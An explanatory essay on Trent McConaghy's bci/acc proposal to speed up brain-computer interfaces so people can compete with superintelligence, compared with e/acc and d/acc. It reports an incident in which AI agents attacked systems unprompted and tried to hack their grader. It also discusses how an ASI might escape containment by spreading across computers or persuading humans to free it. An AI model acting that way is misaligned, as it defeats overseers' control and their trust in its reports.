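# Trent McConaghy's bci/acc: Brain-Computer Interfaces to Keep Humans Competitive With Superintelligence

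## What bci/acc is and how it relates to e/acc and d/acc

bci/acc is a proposal by the entrepreneur and AI engineer Trent McConaghy to speed up the development and mass adoption of brain-computer interfaces, so that people can compete with artificial superintelligence instead of falling behind it. Each person's brain would gain a computer of its own, a "silicon co-processor", over a link so fast that the two work as one mind.

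A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Some BCIs sit on the scalp and pick up faint electrical activity through the skull, while others need surgery. McConaghy's scheme depends on greatly increasing bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between brain and machine each second. The "acc" is short for accelerationism and is borrowed from e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement for building technology, including AI, as fast as possible. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, coined another variation, d/acc, for his programme of speeding up defensive and decentralised technologies in particular.

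McConaghy came to the subject from chip design. In an early 2024 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, he recalled that his first company wrote software that invented analog circuits without human help. Human designers could see that many of the circuits would fail in practice, for reasons the simulator did not cover. After several rounds of adding constraints, the company rebuilt the software as a tool that engineers could steer. His later project, Ocean Protocol, combines AI with blockchains (shared ledgers that many independent computers maintain) and aims to let people control their own data.

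His interest in BCIs is older than either business. In the 1990s he tried a finger sensor that let players steer a skier in a video game by thinking, and he hit about 70 percent of the poles. The sensor read electrical signals from the skin, so it was not strictly a BCI. He kept buying consumer devices but never found a signal good enough to build a company on. Around 2014 he began to see BCIs as an answer to the risk from superintelligence. He hesitated to say so in public because the idea sounded wild, and first published on it, quietly, in 2016.

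McConaghy wrote the full essay, *bci/acc: A Pragmatic Path to Compete with Artificial Super Intelligence*, after worry about AI had gone mainstream and e/acc had given him a framework. He also presented the argument in two slide decks, *bci/acc* and *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Elon Musk, the obvious forerunner, had argued for years that people would need a high-bandwidth link to computers to keep up with AI, and gave this as a reason for founding the implant company Neuralink.

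### What McConaghy means by superintelligence

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as translation or circuit design. In his slides, McConaghy defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task that previously only a human could do, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that does all of them far better than a human. In the interview, he described ASI more loosely as far better than people in many domains, perhaps by a factor of ten or a thousand. The difference matters for his proposal because a human brain may still contribute something to a joint system if ASI is better at many things, but it is harder to say what the brain would contribute if ASI is better at everything.

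Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its users or humanity want. McConaghy does not think anyone can count on an independent ASI to respect people's rights, and in early 2024 he expected ASI within three to ten years. He therefore wants to accelerate the development of brain-computer interfaces, which is what the "acc" in the name refers to.

### e/acc: trust in competition

A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, Jezos and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, explained the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

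Proponents of e/acc draw on work by the physicist Jeremy England to argue that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. In their view, this tendency produced life and later intelligence, and companies and states are larger organisms of the same sort. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence, because it moves resources towards organisations that use them well.

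Jezos and bayeslord move from physics to policy using Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, a population's average fitness w̄ rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness w among its members: dw̄/dt ∝ Var(w). So a society that keeps many different experiments running should adapt faster than one whose regulators suppress the variety. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators see only part of the system and model it crudely, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads through all of it.

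Fisher's theorem is about genes, and applying it to companies and policies is an analogy. Even if the analogy holds, the theorem is about average fitness, which selection raises partly by eliminating the less fit. If people and AIs are the competing variants, people may be the ones eliminated. Jezos and bayeslord acknowledge this, professing "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expecting intelligence to move to non-biological material to spread to the stars.

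The same trust in competition supports an answer to AI risk, which McConaghy states more explicitly than the founders' notes do. If everyone can build, thousands or even billions of superintelligent systems will keep each other in check. He compares this with the three branches of the United States government and with blockchains, where thousands of computers share control.

Buterin has firsthand experience with blockchains and is much less confident. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls this position "polytheistic AI" and describes it as an unstable equilibrium. Ethereum's community has tried hard to stop any single program from running most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, but this took deliberate coordination. He expects a worse outcome with AI, because a system that improves itself may pull ahead of its rivals,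 and once AIs are stronger than people, nothing outside them can restore the balance.

### How bci/acc can belong to e/acc and reject its answer

McConaghy said on The Jim Rutt Show that bci/acc falls under e/acc and focuses on one part of it. But in both of his slide decks, he lists "Let everyone have at it, speed it up" among the inadequate responses to AI risk because it "doesn't mitigate AI overtaking".

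The two statements are compatible because e/acc is both an attitude to technology and a claim about safety. McConaghy shares the attitude. He is optimistic, wants to build, and doubts that anyone can hold AI back. But he rejects the idea that general acceleration is enough to keep humans competitive. His comparison with the branches of government shows why. Congress, the president and the courts can check each other, but all three are made up of humans. A balance among superintelligent AIs might stop any one of them from ruling the rest and still leave every human powerless. bci/acc accepts the competition and tries to make humans able to take part in it.

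The writings of both movements also support the view that bci/acc is related to e/acc. E/acc's founders, Jezos and bayeslord, count work on moving intelligence to non-biological material among the best ways to advance civilisation, and a brain with a silicon co-processor plausibly qualifies. McConaghy also expects some people to end up running entirely on silicon. But he hopes that some of the minds of the next century will descend from human ones and thinks this is worth fighting for, whereas the founders consider a strict focus on enhancing humans too anthropocentric.

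Some tension remains, because speeding up all technology equally does not change whether ASI or BCIs arrive first. Suppose ASI is ten years away and good enough BCIs are twenty years away. Doubling the speed of both makes that five years and ten, and ASI still arrives first. More generally, if ASI is A years away and BCIs are B years away, and the two fields speed up by factors a and b, BCIs arrive first only if b/a is greater than B/A. McConaghy describes the contest as a horse race that the human side is losing, which implies that B is larger than A, so he needs BCIs to speed up by more than AI does. Better AI may help engineers design better interfaces, but this changes the order only if BCIs gain more from it than AI research does. In practice, then, bci/acc is a proposal about relative speed, which is also the subject of Buterin's d/acc.

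### d/acc and Buterin's case for merging

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* appeared in November 2023 as a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Fortune (2023) reported that Buterin endorsed much of the manifesto but wanted more caution about AI. The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Buterin mainly argues that some technologies make attack easier while others make defence easier, and that societies can stay free more readily where defence is easy. His favourite example is Switzerland, where mountains help with defence. He wants builders to concentrate on technologies such as air filtration, vaccines that local labs can make, secure computer hardware and tools that detect scams.

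He concedes that such defences do not solve the problem of superintelligence. He argues that AI is a new type of mind that may displace humans as the dominant species, so the good record of earlier inventions is less reassuring than usual. He then considers the possible futures and finds problems with most of them.

One is a single global body that builds superintelligence on everyone's behalf. Buterin ran nine polls asking whether people would rather have one organisation monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it, and a majority chose to wait in all nine. The polls were small and the voters presumably already followed him, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. They do suggest that even a technology-friendly audience distrusts a monopoly.

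McConaghy argues that many competing AIs would be unstable, for reasons he draws from Ethereum. Even if they reached a stable balance, people might end up as pets, comfortable but with nothing important to decide, which is how he sees the humans in Iain Banks's Culture novels.

Buterin also does not expect superintelligence to stay obedient to humans. He argues that civilisations that let the machines decide would outcompete those that insisted on human control. The machines might also persuade humans to free them. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and thinks they could persuade the child to sign a release.

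Buterin's remaining option is merging, which means joining a human mind to a computer so closely that the two act as one agent. *My techno-optimism* describes reaching this in stages. The first is software that lets a person and an AI improve a picture together, with feedback throughout, instead of the person typing one request and accepting the result. But Buterin argues that unless a world government can catch every small group with a few graphics chips, somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and nobody working by hand will be able to compete with it. He sees BCIs as the natural next step because they could cut the feedback loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds and reduce the mental effort of using the machine. Later stages include biological improvements to the brain and perhaps uploading, which means running a particular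 person's mind on a computer.

McConaghy expects people to keep their agency along this route because they would take part in each decision. With human feedback at every step, people have less incentive to hand high-level planning to the AI, and the AI is less likely to do something nobody wanted. He also likes the approach politically because it gives developers something to build, which "pause AI" does not.

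Buterin's case has two gaps. Milliseconds measure delay, but McConaghy's argument rests on bandwidth, and a link can respond almost instantly while carrying very little information. Buterin's point about competition also applies to his own solution, because rivals that outperform a civilisation that insists on human control may also outperform a merged mind slowed by its biological half. He does acknowledge that the change may be irreversible, that it may favour the already powerful, and that the devices would read from and write to people's minds. For these reasons he would like a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work.

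In a January 2025 follow-up, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin arranges the path in stages. For now, developers should build AI as a tool and avoid highly autonomous agents. Next, virtual reality, muscle sensors and BCIs should tighten the feedback between people and AI, until superintelligence emerges from a close integration of the two. He says he did not invent this path. He also addresses the objection he found most persuasive, from AI safety researchers, that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technologies will not be enough, and somebody has to slow the dangerous ones.

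Buterin would first rely on legal liability for the harm that AI does. If that proves too weak, he would accept a "soft pause", which Windows Central reported as the capability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. In one version he describes, industrial AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies each week to keep running. Human agency was still central to his thinking in a May 2026 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*.

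### The three positions compared

| | e/acc | d/acc | bci/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI itself go faster? | Yes | Only with care: AI as a tool for now, and a pause in an emergency | McConaghy expects no slowdown to hold, and plans for a race |
| What deserves a selective push? | Mostly whatever the market picks, plus work on non-biological minds | Defensive technologies, and tools that keep people involved in decisions | BCIs, up to mass adoption |
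| What protects people from a stronger AI? | Competition among many AIs, with no promise that biological humans stay on top | Defences against hacking, disease and manipulation, and later merging | A co-processor that works as part of the person |
| What is decentralisation for? | Variety, and faster adaptation | Keeping any small group or any AI from taking control | Keeping people in control of their own thoughts and co-processors |

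Buterin describes d/acc as a more selective subspecies of e/acc, so he and McConaghy both present their positions as offshoots of e/acc. In the 2025 essay, Buterin writes that decentralised acceleration without attention to defence may prevent a dictatorship by one group but does not deal with humanity as a whole losing power to AI. McConaghy makes nearly the same objection to e/acc in his slides.

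McConaghy and Buterin are both interested in decentralisation but emphasise different aspects of it. McConaghy adapts a cryptocurrency slogan into "Not your keys, not your thoughts". He thinks people with BCIs should hold the cryptographic keys to their own brain data, and that the data and computing should run on networks that no single company owns. He admits that nobody has worked out how to do this yet. Buterin worries more about who develops the devices. He notes that most of the leading BCI projects are proprietary, which damages public trust and turns attention to rivalry between firms. He wants public funding mechanisms that would let open projects survive.

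McConaghy and Buterin disagree most sharply about whether to slow AI down. In the arithmetic above, a pause on AI lowers a, which helps BCIs arrive in time just as faster work on BCIs does. Buterin is willing to use both. McConaghy thinks a slowdown fails as soon as one country or company defects, so he has to get the entire relative gain from speeding up BCIs.

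## McConaghy's argument, step by step

McConaghy reaches bci/acc largely by elimination. He goes through the usual answers to the risk from superintelligence, finds a fault in each, and keeps the one he thinks could still work. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. ASI will probably arrive soon. In early 2024, McConaghy expected it in three to ten years.
2. An independent ASI might not respect people's rights, and nobody can guarantee that it will.
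3. People want a role in the future, so they should not simply hand it over to AI.
4. Nobody can reliably confine an ASI, hold back its development, or make it safe with additions after training. Competition among many ASIs would not keep humans in the running either.
5. Human minds can therefore stay competitive only by gaining hardware that improves as quickly as the hardware AI runs on.
6. Uploading would achieve this but is too far off. BCIs already work well enough for engineers to improve them.
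7. A computer can add little to a brain if the link between them is slow, so bandwidth has to rise enormously, and at least millions of people need access to it.
8. Consumer demand and fear of AI can drive that rise.

So people who want humans to keep a place in the future should speed up BCIs.

McConaghy sometimes claims more than this. In CoinDesk's *Humanity's Only Hope* (2025), the listing for a conference session, he calls upgrading ourselves with BCIs the only hope once AI becomes smarter than people. That claim is false if any of the rejected answers works. A more modest version treats BCIs as insurance in case alignment and a slowdown both fail. Someone who thinks either has a decent chance could still want BCIs, as long as they do not add to the danger.

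### The forecast and the ants

McConaghy told The Jim Rutt Show that he based his forecast on conversations, reading and the surging demand for AI chips. He puts one person's computing power at 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations a second), and said that some systems already had a hundred times that. The comparison is weak support for a date, because nobody knows how much computing power a brain uses, or how much depends on software. Rutt suspected that ASI was more than ten years away.

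The forecast, which runs from early 2027 to early 2034, still looks reasonable almost three years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies where this is happening.

McConaghy compares people to ants to explain why ASI would be dangerous. People are perhaps a thousand times smarter than ants and do not give ants rights. If ASI is a thousand times smarter than people, people will be in the ants' position. Wilser, in *Is Crypto-AI Really a Match Made in Heaven?*, reported an earlier version in which the ants can talk and ask humans to be only as smart as ants, but the humans ignore them.

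The comparison does not show that ASI will be hostile, but McConaghy claims only that ASI is not certain to respect people. He allows that the chance could be 10 percent or 90 percent. But people train AI systems and may be able to shape their goals, while ants did not design humans. The ants' request is also a poor analogy for an AI slowdown, because people who want a slowdown are asking companies and governments for it before ASI exists, rather than asking ASI.

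### The responses he rejects

McConaghy says some people, including Google co-founder Larry Page, would accept AI as the next stage of evolution. McConaghy worked for a long time on algorithms that imitate evolution, and he thinks AI could well become that next stage. He objects because he is human and wants humanity to stick around. That is a preference, so evidence about AI can't refute it, but most people probably share it.

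McConaghy rejects the proposal to keep ASI in a sealed computer system and unplug it if it misbehaves. He argues that a superintelligent system would first spread itself over many computers, and points out that nobody can switch off Bitcoin because tens of thousands of computers run it. He doubts that stronger locks would help because, as he writes in his slides, "humans are gullible". The hacker Kevin Mitnick got into many systems by phoning staff with a sad story and asking for a password, and an ASI should be more persuasive than he was.

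Bitcoin is an imperfect comparison, because its users choose to keep it running and a large AI model needs far more specialised hardware than a Bitcoin node. Still, recent events support McConaghy's argument. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the grader evaluating their work. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

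McConaghy's slides also mention asking an AGI to solve the problem, and he responds only with a clown emoji. He presumably means that people would need to trust the AGI before they could trust its solution. His only comment on adding safeguards after training is "endless jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI system to ignore its safeguards, and users keep finding new ones.

McConaghy is more sympathetic to aligning an AI while it grows. Asked whether people can align something a thousand times smarter than they are, he answers "Start with 1x", meaning that control should begin while the system is no more capable than its user. His own scheme applies this idea to the co-processor. But the idea also weakens the point he makes with the clown emoji, because alignment researchers could start at 1x too, and use each system they trust to help check a slightly stronger one.

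### Would slowing down help?

McConaghy's first objection to a slowdown is that a single defector could dominate the others. He sees AI as a race between the United States and China, with too much at stake for either to hold back. He also argues that a slowdown leaves the original problem unsolved, and he suspects that governments would use safety as an excuse for more surveillance and control.

Diplomacy in 2026 mostly supports McConaghy's point about defection. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the United States and China to pace AI development, but Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts did not expect the two presidents to agree. The September summit led instead to an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant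 Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded that neither government intends to slow down. In November the presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side has explained how this will work.

McConaghy's objection is strongest against a slowdown that nobody can check, and it does not show that every slowdown is impossible. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, also accepts that a one-sided slowdown fails, and surveys ways for the two countries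 to verify a joint one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

One defector is not always enough, either, because a country three years behind needs time to catch up, and the others can use that time.

McConaghy's other objection concerns whether they would use it well. Rutt replied as he would expect Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for many years, to reply. He said that nobody has a solution yet, so researchers need another ten years to find one. McConaghy answered that there are already several interesting ideas. But his own idea also needs time, so he would benefit from a delay.

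Amodei makes a better case for delay because he explains how researchers would use the time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them would have taught researchers little about aligning more capable ones. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

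Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading AI company, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to attempt a global agreement. He does not want to halt development. Anthropic has committed to letting the evaluators in, but the limits require other companies and governments to cooperate. McConaghy is right that delay alone doesn't solve the problem, but it may give researchers the chance to solve it.

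### Why brains need silicon, and why bandwidth matters

McConaghy's remaining option is to make people more capable. He says they need a "competitive substrate", a substrate being the material a mind runs on. Human brains change very little between generations. AI runs on silicon chips, and for decades engineers have halved the area of a transistor every 18 months to two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Anything that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty, so a brain that stays the same will fall behind however large its lead was. McConaghy thinks anything connected to silicon tends to grow exponentially, so he wants to connect brains to it.

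A slow link to the co-processor would waste most of its benefit. McConaghy thinks much faster than he can talk, so if he and the co-processor could only exchange words, both would spend most of their time waiting. He would also find it harder to keep the co-processor aligned with his goals.

In his longer deck, McConaghy predicts that a co-processor will offer more than 100 times a brain's storage and computing power, with a similar increase in bandwidth. *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies* raises these figures to a million times the storage and computing power and a thousand times the bandwidth. He does not derive either set of figures, so they are best treated as illustrations.

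A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, which makes a similar case for enhancing humans, questions whether bandwidth is the real limit. The commenter argues that a helpful AI can already understand a great deal from speech, and that people may think too slowly to benefit from a faster link. The commenter adds that much of the variation in human ability comes from early brain development, which would make adults hard to enhance. McConaghy could reply that the extra thinking would happen in the co-processor, and that the link would make its results part of the person's own thought. This may be possible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

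Uploading would avoid the bottleneck because the whole mind would run on silicon. McConaghy would love to see scientists attempt it, but he considers it mostly an unsolved scientific problem. Rutt doubted that it would happen even by 2042. McConaghy prefers BCIs because they already exist and he thinks the remaining problems are mainly engineering. That is fair for a device that moves a cursor or types, but it is much less clear for one that extends a person's thinking, because scientists do not yet know what signals it would need to exchange with the brain. Wilser reported in 2023 that McConaghy thought the technology was years or even decades away.

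### Implants first or masses first

High-bandwidth BCIs face three obstacles: engineers have to build them, regulators have to approve them, and healthy people have to want them. McConaghy describes two routes that address these obstacles in different orders.

Neuralink starts with implants. It worked on the engineering first, then regulation, and had just announced its first human implant when McConaghy gave his interview. Acceptance by healthy people comes last because Neuralink's first users are patients. This route is slow. Works in Progress' *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025) reported that no BCI had yet been approved for use outside clinical trials, and that people in the field expected the first US approvals within five years.

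Approval may not be enough to make implants popular. Tom Oxley, a neurologist at the implant company Synchron, told Fortune (2024) that open brain surgery has never scaled up. He thinks BCIs will become widespread only if doctors can insert them with catheters. Oxley has a commercial interest in this claim because Synchron uses that approach. Still, a counterexample is hard to think of.

The masses-first route starts with a partial answer to the engineering problem, such as a headset with EEG (scalp) sensors. Regulation is much simpler because nobody needs surgery. A company can then work on public acceptance by making a product people enjoy. As users ask for better performance, the difficult engineering and regulatory problems return, but by then millions of customers may want them solved.

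McConaghy complains that BCI regulation has a "bike-shedding problem", a phrase from a story about a committee that neglects the safety of a nuclear reactor and argues about the bike shed. He says regulators give 95 percent of their attention to the safety of a device for a particular ailment and 5 percent to the existential risk for everyone. The percentages are rhetorical. Clinical trials can measure whether an implant causes infections but not whether it helps humanity compete with ASI. The patient also bears the surgical risk now, for a benefit to humanity that depends on every other step in McConaghy's argument.

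### Silent messaging

McConaghy's leading example of a masses-first product is silent messaging, which means sending text or voice by thinking about it. A user could enter text with eye movements, a BCI, or throat sensors that detect silently formed words. These methods can be combined, for example by using eye tracking to move a pointer and EEG to click. Replies would appear as subtitles on glasses, so the device would not need to write to the brain. The same equipment could send questions to a chatbot.

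Rutt was not convinced. He had bought Google Glass, found no use for it and given it away, and he did not want to wear something on his face to send slow messages. He thought a new product had to be about five times better than a phone. McConaghy agreed that it needed to be five or ten times better on some important measure, but thought silence might be enough in some situations.

A fivefold improvement in speed alone would be hard to achieve. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to get out a phone and send a ten-word message. Five times faster means sending it in four seconds, or 150 words a minute. Built In's *Brain Implants Will Arrive Sooner Than You Think. What Does That Mean?* describes Facebook's interest in a silent interface that could type 100 words a minute. At that rate, the message would take six seconds. Facebook helped to fund research on decoding speech from brain recordings, but apparently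 did not find the results convincing enough to go ahead with a headset for sending texts by thought.

If eye tracking and throat sensors turn out to be good enough, people may adopt silent messaging without wanting a BCI. McConaghy expects eye tracking to help bring people to BCIs because it already feels a little like controlling a computer by thought, but it might also satisfy the demand he is relying on.

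McConaghy also imagines "perfect memory", in which glasses record what a person sees and let them search the recordings later. Friends could share these visual memories. In a "mind meld", people would converse in pictures. Near-infrared sensors, which track blood flow, would pick up a rough image from the user's visual cortex. An AI would turn this into a clear picture, which the user would refine within a few seconds and send. Rutt suspected that fast conversations of this kind would need deeper implants. McConaghy does not know which product will catch on, and would like to see 10, 50 or even 100 companies try different ones.

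### What would move people on to implants

Scalp sensors have limited bandwidth, so McConaghy expects people to move on to implants or optogenetics, in which scientists genetically modify neurons so that light can control them. Related methods make active neurons give off light, which a device can read. His slides describe optogenetics as "semi-invasive", which may understate how invasive it is to change the genes of brain cells.

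McConaghy expects consumer demand to drive part of the adoption of brain implants. People will want to perform better, and they will compare themselves with patients who received implants for medical reasons and can now do more than they can. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix made a similar prediction at the TED 2026 conference, telling the audience that a colleague would get a brain chip first and that they would hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, before giving in (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). Unlike smartphones, however, implants require surgery. This kind of demand can also leave people with little choice, because those who refuse may lose out at work even if they were happy without an implant.

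Fear of AI is the other pressure. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Musk, who gave this fear as a reason for founding Neuralink, has since used it to justify making more of the company's chips. But one person's implant does almost nothing to protect humanity, so fear gives individuals a weaker reason to have surgery than it gives governments to permit it. McConaghy predicts that Western governments will allow enhancement because of the risk from AI, or that "hungry smaller nations will do it first". He also argues against an AI slowdown on the grounds that one permissive country is enough to break a ban, but in the case of enhancement he welcomes that result.

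### The growth path

McConaghy expects the co-processor to grow in stages once people have high-bandwidth devices. It would start with about 10 percent of the brain's computing power, rise to 50 and then 80 percent, and then match the brain. After that, it would grow to 2, 5, 10, 100 and finally 1,000 times the brain's power.

Computers with more than 10 percent of a brain's estimated power are already common. McConaghy starts with a low-powered co-processor because a powerful computer on a slow link would feel like a separate being, and the brain would struggle to control it. Each improvement in bandwidth would allow a more powerful co-processor, and users who wanted to think faster or earn more would pay for the next upgrade.

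If a brain runs at 20 petaflops, as McConaghy estimates, the co-processor would grow from 2 petaflops to 20,000. The brain's share of the total computing power is 1/(1 + r), where r is the co-processor's power divided by the brain's. That share would fall from about 91 percent at the start to half when the two are equal, and to 0.1 percent when the co-processor is a thousand times as powerful.

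## Could people with brain interfaces keep pace with AI?

A co-processor a thousand times as powerful as a brain will not help people compete if an independent ASI has already taken over. *We have to Upgrade*, from early 2023, offers a guess that people would need about 15 years to upgrade their minds but would lose control of AI in about six (three or four years until AGI, then another two or three). On these figures, BCIs would arrive first only if work on them sped up more than two and a half times as much as work on AI.

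Some commenters thought even 15 years was too optimistic. One put the chance at essentially zero, arguing that nobody knows how to raise human intelligence much, and that even a method that already worked in chimpanzees might need 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and testing. Another had left a neuroscience PhD for AI safety after concluding that substantial enhancement was more like 50 to 75 years away. These are personal guesses, and the devices are better evidence of how soon enhancement could arrive.

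### What BCIs can do now

On 28 January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement (Vance, *The Merge*). The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about it. By November 2026, Neuralink had more than 30 participants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, had allowed it to start a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. This permission lets Neuralink test the implant, but not sell it (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

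*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how useful a BCI can be. It followed a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software turns the signals into words on a screen. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute and rated 92 percent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, including sentences he had corrected himself.

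This has changed his life, but it is not especially fast. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists earlier systems that reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and 78 with a much smaller vocabulary. It gives typical speeds of 36 words a minute for typing on a phone and 160 for conversation. Recent progress has therefore improved reliability more than speed, although everyday use is a harder test than a laboratory session.

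Healthy people would gain little from a speech BCI, because they can already dictate to a computer at the speed of conversation. Even a perfect one would mainly let them do it silently. McConaghy's proposal requires devices that let people do something they cannot do at all today.

### Why demand may not produce them

Current implants have few connections to the brain. Synchron's has about 16 channels, Neuralink's about 1,000, Paradromics' about 1,600 and Precision Neuroscience's about 4,000. A co-processor that works like another part of the brain may need hundreds of millions of channels. For comparison, roughly 200 million nerve fibres join the brain's two halves. Going from 1,000 to 200 million takes between 17 and 18 doublings.

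The medical market gives companies little reason to build implants with very large numbers of electrodes. A few hundred well-placed electrodes are enough to decode speech or move a cursor, and adding many more raises costs, damages more tissue and makes approval harder. At hundreds of millions of channels, the implant would produce a lot of heat and might need optical cables and active cooling. Few patients would want cables and cooling pipes coming out of their heads, and regulators would have no medical reason to allow them.

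This is a problem for both of McConaghy's routes. The "implants first" route relies on medical devices developing into enhancement devices, but a company can serve its patients very well without getting much closer to a co-processor. The "masses first" route relies on people who like their headsets wanting more bandwidth. They may well want it, but their demand has to sustain the industry through a long period when better devices require surgery and still don't make anyone smarter.

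Merge Labs is the best-funded attempt to avoid this problem. Its co-founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It raised $252 million in its first round, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Merge plans to detect neurons' activity with ultrasound, which reaches centimetres into the brain, while today's electrodes reach millimetres. Special proteins inside the neurons would strengthen the signal. The first devices might sit just outside the brain's protective membrane, and later ones outside the head. Merge wants to increase bandwidth and brain coverage by several orders of magnitude, according to a company post that Tom's Hardware quotes.

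Merge shares McConaghy's goal of mass adoption, but it will start with patients, and its method is at an early stage. The proteins would probably require gene therapy. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and Core Memory puts the cost of an adult dose at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years and says a lot of scientific risk remains, which counts against McConaghy's view that BCIs are now mainly an engineering problem. Blania and his colleagues consulted many scientists and concluded that no existing approach was on course to reach their goal.

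Ultrasound has made some progress toward a brain interface that needs no surgery. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed 3D image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. Aleph hopes to read thoughts from changes in blood flow, and says the physics allows a million separate measurement points. But the image shows only anatomy, and blood flow takes seconds to respond to neurons that fire in milliseconds. Such a device might measure much more of the brain than an implant does and still be too slow for the close feedback that McConaghy and Buterin want.

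### How fast the co-processor would have to grow

The nonprofit METR tracks AI progress using "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

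McConaghy's growth path takes the co-processor from a tenth of the brain's computing power to 1,000 times that of the brain. This 10,000-fold increase requires about 13.3 doublings. He gives no timetable, but finishing in ten years would require a doubling about every nine months. If the co-processor's power doubled every 18 to 24 months, as in Moore's law, the increase would take about 20 to 27 years.

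The nine months and METR's 3.6 months measure different things, since doubling a computer's power does not double the length of the tasks it can do. Large enough computers already exist, so the difficult part is the interface. McConaghy wants the co-processor to grow only as fast as the interface can support, so that it still feels like part of the person. If bandwidth has to grow in proportion to the co-processor's power, someone who gets a new implant every three years needs each one to have 16 times the bandwidth of the last.

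AI can help develop brain interfaces. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that AI will speed up Merge's research in neuroscience, bioengineering and device design, and that OpenAI will work with Merge on scientific models. But some steps are hard to speed up. Card and colleagues had to test their system for nearly two years to show that it works for that long, and a smarter engineer could not have shortened the test. AI developers can test a new model on thousands of tasks in a day, so faster thinking probably helps them more than it helps developers of brain interfaces.

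### Is bandwidth the limit?

Carl Shulman (2023) argued in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* that people may think too slowly to benefit from a faster link.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister quantified the objection in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimated that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. For example, English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because readers can often guess the next one, so a person typing 120 words a minute produces about 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, the man in Card's study produced a little under five. Zheng and Meister expected a Neuralink user to communicate at about 10 bits per second too, and suggested that a telephone would work just as well.

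Card's results offer some support for this. The man's speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to make sounds and just moved his face, which he found less tiring. So at first, his way of speaking limited his speed more than the electrodes did.

In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the estimate leaves out much of what the brain does, such as the constant and largely unconscious adjustments that keep a person upright and moving smoothly. A pianist may choose notes at a modest rate, but the brain must also control dozens of muscles and respond to what the fingers feel.

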